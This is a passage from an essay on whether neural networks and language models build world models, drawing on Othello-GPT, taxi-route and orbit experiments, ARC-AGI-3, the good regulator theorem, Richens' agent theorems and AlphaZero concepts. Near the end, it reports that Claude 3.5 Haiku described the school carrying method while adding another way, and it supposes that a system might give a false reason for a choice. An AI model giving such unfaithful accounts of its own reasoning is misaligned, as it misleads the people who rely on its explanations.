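Li and colleagues found that linear probes recovered the board from the network with high error rates, while non-linear probes had errors as low as 1.7 per cent. But a more powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, linear probes read every square almost perfectly.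 These labels suit the network's task because the same rule for legal moves then applies on every turn. A disc's colour depends on both its ownership and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot separate that combination.

Both teams also edited the network's internal board by flipping or erasing discs. The network then proposed moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Wu (2026) notes in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that some of the edited boards could not arise in ordinary play, so the network cannot have learned its responses to them by rote. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported recovering the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without labelled examples.

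Othello-GPT is good evidence that learning to predict a sequence can produce a state-tracking model that guides behaviour. It is weaker evidence of a predictive model, because the network might recompute each board from the full list of moves. Othello is also a small, closed world whose full state can be worked out from the moves. Even there, Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely less on its model of the board near the end of a game, and suggested that simpler rules become good enough once few squares are empty.

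### Taxi routes and forced turns

The taxi-route model described earlier was one of several that Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and trained networks on three kinds of route through it: the shortest path between two points, the shortest path after street lengths had been randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a random path. Each route was a list of the start, the destination and the turns.

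All three networks nearly always chose a legal next turn, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns were 1,000 discs high, a player who picked columns at random would make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the board.

They therefore added stricter tests. The network should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. If two routes lead to different corners, it should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other. The researchers also simulated detours. At each turn, there was a fixed chance that they would replace the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. Drivers face this when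 a street is closed, although the researchers did not remove any streets from the map.

| Training routes | Same corner recognised | Different corners told apart | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

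The shortest-path network was very fragile. Its training routes averaged about forty tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a forced turn at each turn, roughly a third of routes that long would include one. The thirty-point loss suggests that one unexpected turn was often enough to ruin a route. The random-route network was much more robust, but it failed half of the same-corner tests, and its routes implied the map with invented streets. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was still far from recovering the real map.

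Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this conclusion about the random-route network. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections from the network's activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In 200 cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, they then edited its encoded position to another corner that was also one move away but in a different direction. The network chose the turn that was right from the new corner in 93 per cent of these cases. It never chose that turn without an edit, and chose it only 8 per cent of the time when the edit used random corners.

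Beckmann and colleagues tested separately whether the network represents the streets, which corresponds to the predictive part of a world model. They activated the code for one corner, fed in a turn, and checked which other corner's code grew most. This was the correct corner for 76.6 per cent of streets, and a more sensitive probe recovered 89.2 per cent of the connections it was tested on. The network also represented the direction of the destination. When the researchers disabled this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant destinations.

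A network with a good map can still invent streets, and Beckmann and colleagues trace these errors to how it stores the map. The codes for thousands of corners overlap, so activating one partly activates others. The signal for the taxi's true position weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. The code for another corner can then become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. When the researchers kept reinforcing the signal for the true position, success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The improvement supports their diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

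Their evidence of a faithful map applies only to the network trained on random routes. In the network trained on shortest paths, they could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections to the same standard, and that network failed every severe detour test. Vafa and colleagues were right that it lacked a faithful map, even though it found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

This difference matters for coordination because a record of people successfully following their conventions, like a set of shortest routes, shows little of what happens when somebody deviates from them. General language models also learn from stories, arguments and complaints about plans that went wrong. These are closer to random routes, though nobody designed them to cover all the ways that plans can fail.

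### Planets without gravity

A network can also predict changes accurately without using the law behind them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would make the same step from predicting orbits to using the law that explains them.

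Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planets moving around suns, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

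The researchers wanted to find out what law the model's predictions followed, so they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples produced five different nonsensical formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

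The comparison was not entirely fair to the network. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the trajectories contained little information about the masses in the law, which the comparison model received directly. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have computed from the positions in its input. The network had probably learned something like Kepler's geometry, which was all its original task required, and could not turn this into a law of force with a little extra training.

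Vafa and colleagues also took a network that could already predict Othello moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the colour of some discs wrong, yet the legal moves on its faulty board were frequently the same as on the real one, so it had learned enough about the board to predict the next move. Beckmann and colleagues likewise found that the taxi network represented corners with the same legal turns in similar ways. They consider this useful because confusing two such corners does no immediate harm. Confusing people in this way could do harm later. For example, two friends may both reply "see you there" but have different places in mind, and a system that groups people by their next remark would treat them alike.

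### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to organise such mixed results. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three levels of it by what is connected.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, where a network links the many ways a thing can appear. The main example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who found a direction in the activations of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held the direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention showed that the direction affected the model's behaviour. But such a test can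 be artificial, since the direction never reaches that strength in normal use.

A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects concepts into facts. It learns some of these facts during training, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. It updates others as it processes its input, as Othello-GPT does with the positions of the discs.

At the highest level, principled understanding, a network has a compact procedure that produces many facts. For example, Nanda and other colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

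The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. To add *a* and *b* modulo 113, it combines the two rotations and then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *k* sets the speed of rotation. The right answer always scores 1. For 55 + 71, the right answer is 13, but with *k* = 1 the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close. With *k* = 40, 14 falls to −0.61, but 78 scores 0.998. Adding the two scores gives 2.00 for 13, 0.39 for 14 and 0.11 for 78. Some wrong answers remain close (16 gets 1.91), and the network combined five speeds to rule them out.

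Unlike the orbit network, this network has a procedure that works in every case of its kind. It learned the procedure only when the researchers penalised large weights during training, which favours compact solutions. Beckmann and Queloz think that such procedures exist alongside cruder methods. A language model may use a general procedure for one task, a memorised passage for another and a rough rule of thumb for a third.

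If these experimental results are right, the general claim that language models lack a true understanding of the world is false on a model-based account of understanding. Anyone who uses that claim against a coordinating system must say which part of the world the system fails to represent. In the café and station examples, the relevant part is what people expect of one another, and none of these experiments tested whether language models represent those expectations.

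### Whether tracking the world is understanding it

The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that there was no agreed test for understanding, but that he found Othello-GPT compelling evidence that language models build world models and that "to some extent, they do understand the world". *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that having a world model, in the sense of representing states and the changes between them, would not be enough to understand as people do. The paper does not deny that AI systems might understand.

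The first case is a computer made of dominoes, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so signals can travel around the network repeatedly. To test whether 641 is a prime number, someone places 641 dominoes in the input section and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a certain row of dominoes falls. For 641, the row stays standing. With a model that tracks every domino, we can explain this only by noting that the neighbouring dominoes did not fall either. The fact that 641 is prime explains the whole pattern.

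A reader can check every step of a mathematical proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Similarly, a student can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

One could answer that a world model may include abstract states, such as "this number is prime". Gupta and Pruthi reply that if states can be anything, no failure of understanding could count against the theory. This is a fair objection to the theory in general, but less persuasive about a particular network. Researchers can use a probe to look for a representation of primality, change any representation they find, and see whether the network's answers change accordingly. They may find nothing, so the claim that the network represents primality can be refuted.

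The domino case also shows why representing an abstract state is useful. A system that tracks each domino predicts the machine perfectly, but it has to work through the whole cascade every time. A system that represents primality can predict the result for a new number without following any dominoes. Social conventions allow a similar shortcut. If two friends have agreed to meet at the station whenever it rains, a system that represents the agreement can predict both journeys from the weather, while a system that only follows the friends' movements street by street can't predict the journeys until they set out.

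### Using a map and making one

A system with a perfect map of one town may be unable to map another. Wu examines this possibility by imagining two systems with the same correct map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both can answer any question about this map, including new ones. Both then receive reports about a new set of connections between the places, covering all fifteen possible pairs. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using its old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference.

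Wu generalises the point into a list of what different kinds of evidence support.

| What a system has shown | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises a thing in different forms | Recognising the thing in similar variations | Learning to recognise new kinds of thing |
| It applies a rule or map correctly | Answering new questions with the same rule or map | Discovering the rule or map |
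| It learns from complete descriptions | Using other rules that someone explains | Working out rules from examples |
| It learns from examples | Learning similar rules from other examples | Choosing what to observe |
| It keeps and reuses what it learned | Reuse after similar interruptions | Longer or broader accumulation |

The Golden Gate Bridge result belongs in the first row, and Othello-GPT and modular addition belong in the second. On this analysis, Ng was right about what Othello-GPT could do with its board, but the experiment does not show that the trained network could learn another game by watching it. Coordination in unfamiliar situations often requires the abilities in the lower rows. A newcomer whose colleagues tell her that they always meet at the café on Fridays only has to apply a rule, but if nobody tells her, she has to work out the rule from where people go, and perhaps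 decide whom to follow.

In the original ARC puzzles, which Wu discusses, the solver sees a few examples of a rule and must apply it to a new case. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead places a system in small interactive environments without instructions. The system has to try actions to discover what they do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the environments.

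At the time of release, the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the top score at 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and an April revision put it at 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation verified these and the later scores on a semi-private set of environments. On 24 July, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it reported 30.16 per cent for that model. On 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported 62.7 per cent for the model with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

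A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. The foundation treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models, so 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The two scores come from the same day, so the difference between them does not reflect improvement over time. Wu's analysis suggests crediting the higher score to the model and its software together, because a score alone is not enough to tell whether the software only preserved what the model had worked out or did some of the work itself. The combination matters more for practical questions about coordination, because people deal with agents rather than with models alone.

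In March one could still use this test to argue that language models couldn't build their own model of an unfamiliar environment, but by September that argument had failed for environments of this kind. But these environments are small and follow fixed rules, and developers who know the format can train their systems on similar ones. Success in an environment also doesn't show that a system will remember what it learned there when it moves on to something else.

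The best-known sceptics have not changed their minds. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that AI systems needed enormous numbers of trials and were still far less reliable than people at tasks such as driving. He suggested that the answer might lie in how people and animals learn models of the way the world works. In September 2026, the outlet Alliancy reported his view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence that these systems can learn a new environment while working in it, but they do not address his objection to the amount of training needed beforehand or show that the same systems would be reliable on a busy road.

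Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (7 September 2026) that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that it was, so Marcus can accept the scores without changing his position. But a system well short of general intelligence could still learn where a group of people prefers to meet.

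## Whether competent action requires a world model

Researchers can look inside a network to learn what that particular network represents. A theorem could show more generally that any system that acts well enough must have a model of its world, whatever its design. Success at coordination would then be evidence of a world model, and the lack of one would be a reason to expect failure.

### The good regulator theorem

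The best-known claim of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a system whose events vary, a regulator that responds to them, and an outcome that depends on both. In one example, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind vary, the hunter adjusts, and the shot hits or misses. The paper counts regulation as successful when it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and largest when every outcome is equally likely.

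To prove this, suppose that a regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same situation, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the outcome that is already more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower their entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given situation must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without doing worse. The result is a rule that assigns a single action to each situation, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

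That is much less than their title suggests. "If it rains, go to the station, and otherwise go to the café" is a model in this sense, but nobody could use it to predict anything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a rule could even assign the same action to every situation. Low entropy also doesn't make a result good, since an airport where every plane crashes has perfectly predictable outcomes.

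Conant and Ashby limited the theorem to the simplest optimal regulators. They accepted that needlessly complicated regulators might do equally well without being models, yet they concluded that the brain must model its environment. The proof supports only the weaker conclusion that an efficient brain would respond consistently to the same situation.

### The world as its own best model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that competent action does not require a world model. Richens and colleagues summarise his view as the proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a continual loop of perceiving and acting, without explicit representations. For example, a robot can get down a corridor without a map by repeatedly sensing the walls and steering away from the nearer one.

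People can sometimes coordinate without forecasting each other's movements far ahead, as when two people carrying a sofa downstairs adjust to each other's pull. This depends on fast feedback and correctable mistakes. Two friends trying to meet after losing phone contact, however, get no feedback until both have chosen where to go.

Brooks later wrote that critics often took his paper *Intelligence without Representation* to advocate "absolutely no representation", as quoted in a historical article of the same title. This suggests he saw his own position as less extreme. The good regulator theorem does not refute even the extreme version, because a robot with one fixed reaction to each sensor reading already has what Conant and Ashby call a model. To disagree with Brooks on substance, a critic has to claim that competent agents need a model that predicts.

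### How choices reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a claim of that kind. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, where *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) is the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s*′. This is the predictive part of a world model, so a system that only tracks the current state would not qualify.

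The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent has at least two possible actions and can always see the current state, and that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action and never change. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other.

The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, each of which specifies a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several sub-goals in order and can include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and alert them. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

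The failure rate δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it with probability at least 0.72. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*. In the original theorem, it must also not choose at random. Nothing else about the agent matters, including how it was built or trained.

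Suppose a courier in a small town can board a tram at the café. It takes her to the station with probability 0.3 and otherwise to the depot, and she can always get back to the café. We want to find out this probability by watching her choices. We give her a goal with two alternatives:

- raise a green flag, then take ten tram rides of which at most *k* end at the station;
- raise a red flag, then take ten tram rides of which more than *k* end at the station.

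The flag commits her to one alternative before her first ride. With *k* = 2, green succeeds with probability 0.38 and red with 0.62, so red is the better choice. With *k* = 3, green succeeds with probability 0.65 and red with 0.35, so green is better. If we raise *k* one step at a time, she switches from red to green at *k* = 3. Someone who has never seen the tram can then estimate the probability as 3/10.

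An imperfect courier may choose the worse flag when the two are nearly equally likely to succeed. With δ = 0.1, she may do so only if the worse flag is at least 90 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. That never happens here, so she still switches at 3. With δ = 0.4, she could switch at 2, and the estimate would be 0.2.

Each ride adds two sub-goals, boarding at the café and ending at the right kind of place, and the flag adds one more. Ten rides therefore make a goal of depth 21. In general, Richens and colleagues show that an observer can use such choices to estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

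√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))),

where *P* is the true probability. The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. With δ = 0.1 it takes these values.

| Goal depth *n* | Attempts | Bound for *P* = 0.5 | Bound for *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.033 | 0.007 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may reach goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 501 its bound for *P* = 0.5 is 0.1, slightly tighter than the bound for the much more successful agent at depth 51.

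The bound is less informative for rare events. For *P* = 0.01 at depth 51, it is twice the probability, so an agent could satisfy it while treating the event as impossible. There is about a 78 per cent chance that an event with this probability never occurs in 25 attempts. A courier offered "never" or "at least once" should therefore choose "never", as she would if the event were impossible. To bring the bound down to half the probability, she would have to handle goals of depth 881. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

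### What the proof establishes

The researchers also tried the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

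These agents already planned with a learned model, which the method could not access. The experiment is therefore evidence that one can recover a model from an agent's choices even when the assumptions fail, but not that agents trained without an explicit model develop one. The argument for that second claim depends on the proof.

The proof also applies to agents that nobody would describe as having a picture of the world. For example, the tram's probability can be read from a list that says which flag to raise for each value of *k*. In the earlier example of two programs that predict falling objects, the theorem would apply to LOOK-UP as much as to EQUATION if both chose well. It shows that the agent must contain the information, but not what form the information takes.

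Brooks could accept much of this, since he objected to explicit representations. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that some people apply it even to a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions. In that sense, a purely reactive robot may have a world model even if engineers can't identify any part of it as the model. The theorem does refute Brooks, for environments that satisfy its assumptions, if his view is that an agent can handle many long tasks without having acquired accurate information about how its world changes.

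The result also means that a sceptic cannot accept that an agent built on a language model reliably reaches a wide range of distant goals in such an environment while denying that it contains a predictive model of that environment. The sceptic has to dispute the agent's competence or argue that understanding takes more than this kind of model.

### When only the next outcome matters

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about myopic agents, which pursue only outcomes that follow immediately from their first action. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, an observer cannot use its choices to narrow down the transition probabilities. In a world where every action has the same effects, every choice is equally good, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the choices cannot rule out that the agent lives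 in such a world.

A myopic agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good that action is. Similarly, in one round of the matching game, the café is the best choice if the other friend is more likely to go there, whether the probability is 51 per cent or 99 per cent. A player who can rank the options by likelihood can always make the best choice without knowing the probabilities or the reasons behind them.

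However, the second theorem covers goals that an agent either reaches or misses. When payoffs vary, even immediate choices can reveal probabilities. In the earlier stag hunt, where a shared stag was worth 4 to each hunter, hunting stag was the better choice only if the other hunter's probability of joining was above 1/3. If a shared stag is worth *V* instead, the threshold becomes 1/(*V* − 1), which is 1/2 for *V* = 3 and 1/5 for *V* = 6. A hunter who rightly hunts hare at *V* = 3 and stag at *V* = 4 has shown that the probability lies between 1/3 and 1/2. To choose well at every value of *V*, she would have to know the probability exactly. A player who faces the same decision repeatedly can therefore choose well with much less knowledge than one whose stakes change.

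### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. One change lets the agent choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without this limit, the agent could toss a coin between the two flags every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Allowing random choice also loosens the guarantee. With δ = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, the new bound is about 0.046 for 250 attempts and about 0.19 for 25, where the original bound was 0.105.

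The original proof also used goals with a huge number of alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes replaced these with goals that have only two, such as "the tram reaches the station *r* times in a row" and "it misses the station *m* times in a row". The agent therefore has to be good at far fewer goals, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

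More surprisingly, the theorem extends to agents that cannot see what state they are in, even if every state looks the same to them. A blindfolded courier, for example, can wander at random after raising her flag and will eventually board at the café often enough. She needs intelligence only to choose the flag, and to choose well she must know how likely the tram is to reach the station. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve its goal without knowing that it has done so.

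This depends on how the goals are defined. They refer to the courier's actual location and have no deadline. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and points out that an agent whose goals concern only its observations need not know the underlying world. The second point matters for systems that deal with people, whose beliefs and intentions are hidden. A mediator that only has to get both sides to say they are satisfied can succeed without any information about whether they are, but one that has to satisfy them cannot rely only on what they say.

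### People who adapt

All these proofs assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed, which fits people badly. The courier can take the tram 25 times because earlier rides don't affect later ones. But a friend who has twice waited at the café in vain is less likely to go there a third time.

One could try to fix this by counting the friend's memories as part of the state, so that "at home, never let down" and "at home, let down twice" are different states. The probabilities might then be stable, but the proof also assumes the agent can return to a state as often as it likes, and nobody can return a friend to never having been let down. Conant and Ashby say their own theorem still holds for a system that changes slowly, if the model changes with it. That might apply to a town's habits about where to meet, but one person's trust can disappear in an afternoon.

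The difficulty remains in Zhu's newer framework, which describes agents that must work out from experience which of many environments they are in. The framework assumes that the environment stays the same within an episode. A person who learns about the agent while the agent learns about her breaks this assumption, unless the state description includes everything she has learned.

The conclusion can still be true even if an assumption fails. Richens and colleagues expect the constraints on agents to be stronger in more realistic environments, though they have not proved it. They also say that where learning an accurate model is infeasible, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and will have to learn as it goes. Much of social life may be like that, and people seem to manage it partly by asking each other questions.

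The theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, so unfamiliar situations are a further problem. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Together the two results imply that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Suppose Ana and Ben always arrive at the café together on Fridays. An agent can meet them there without knowing whether Ana follows Ben or Ben follows Ana, but if Ben moves away, it must know who follows whom to predict whether Ana will still come.

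Finally, an observer may be able to recover a model that the agent never uses. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. The observer also supplies the list of states. Researchers who ask how likely "offended" is to follow "interrupted" get an answer in those terms, even if the agent sorts people's behaviour into categories that have no human names.

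Researchers can use the same procedure to look for an agent's mistaken beliefs. If they assume that the agent acts sensibly given its own beliefs, rather than that it succeeds, the procedure recovers the probabilities it acts on, including the wrong ones. For example, an agent that expects people to keep every appointment would reveal this through the bets it took.

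## How a machine's model of the world can differ from a human's

A machine may model the world accurately but differently from a person. It may use concepts that people lack, or reach the same answers by a different procedure. It may represent some aspects of a thing much better than others, or have one ability without another that nearly always accompanies it in people. Each of these differences can occur without the others, and each causes a different problem for people who have to coordinate with the machine.

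### A chess idea without a name

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

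The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and they needed a way to find these directions without knowing beforehand what each one represented. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and one it judged worse, and recorded the activations **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ after each move *t*. They then searched for a vector **v**, with as many zero entries as possible, such that **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step. Such a vector represents something that the preferred continuation has more of than the worse one, or less of if the inequality is reversed.

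Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then compared how well each vector could be rebuilt from activations produced by AlphaZero's own games with how well it could be rebuilt from those produced by human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

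Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, but by very different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

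Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had just learned to look for strange moves. No other group of grandmasters studied ordinary AlphaZero positions for comparison. The tests on student networks did include such a comparison, and the networks improved much less when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The evidence that the concepts are real and learnable is therefore stronger for machines than for people.

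One chess puzzle illustrates a new concept. The grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The position is the same as the grandmaster's except that Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

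Chess players already have names for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen. The new part here is combining them, against the usual advice to protect valuable pieces. Schut and colleagues suspect that people develop fixed habits about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero had no such habits to overcome. Some differences between human and machine concepts may therefore lie in how the machine connects ideas that people already have.

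In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, such as texture patterns that help classify images but people do not use. By his standard, AlphaZero's concept is only partly human, because a grandmaster could apply it after the lesson but the researchers found it difficult to label without oversimplifying.

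Such ideas are harder to use with a partner. If two players shared the white pieces and took turns, a teammate who saw no reason for the bishop's detour might spoil it.

### Two routes to the same sum

A machine can also share a concept with people but apply it by a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. If the estimated range is 88 to 97, for example, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

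When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way to add during training. The small network described earlier, which adds by combining rotations, uses a method even less like the one taught in schools, though it can't explain what it does.

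*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. The school method is behaviourally faithful for this sum but not explanatorily faithful.

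Different methods of addition produce different errors. If the correct sum is 95, a person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A machine whose rough estimate is too high could answer 105, which forgetting to carry would never produce. Someone who believed the machine's explanation that it carries the 1 would look for the wrong errors.

Partners often use each other's explanations to predict what they will do. If a friend says she chose the café because it was raining, we expect her to choose differently on a dry day. An AI system might choose the café because most people who send messages like ours end up there, but say it was because of the rain, since people often give reasons like that. Its explanation would then do little to help us predict its next choice. Repeating the request with different weather would be a better way to test whether rain affected the choice than asking the system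 for its reason again.

### What text leaves out

Machines and people also differ in which aspects of a thing they know well. Psychologists measure some of these aspects by asking many people to rate words. For the Glasgow norms, participants rated 5,553 English words on nine scales, including how pleasant, exciting or familiar each word was. For the Lancaster norms, they rated about 40,000 words on how strongly they associated each one with six kinds of perception (touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and sensations inside the body) and with actions of five parts of the body.

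Xu, Peng and colleagues put similar questions to language models and compared the answers with people's ratings. An early version of their study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), describes how they selected 4,442 words that appear in both sets of human ratings. The final version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), reports that the models' answers matched people's ratings most closely on features that have little to do with the senses, less closely on sensory features, and least closely on features of bodily movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on features related to vision.

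One would expect this pattern if text records some parts of human experience better than others. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the study, points out that people acquire concepts both through direct experience and from language alone. A model trained on text has only language, so comparing it with people is a way to estimate what direct experience adds.

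The gap may be smaller than it appears from the ratings, however. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which ran a similar comparison, left out the ratings for parts of the body because the human participants' instructions included pictures of them, which most of the models could not process. Some of the disagreement about movement could therefore come from the instructions. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Wu, Conde and colleagues in which models' ratings improved substantially after extra training on part of the Lancaster norms. That training may have taught the models something new about words, or only how to report what they already represented.

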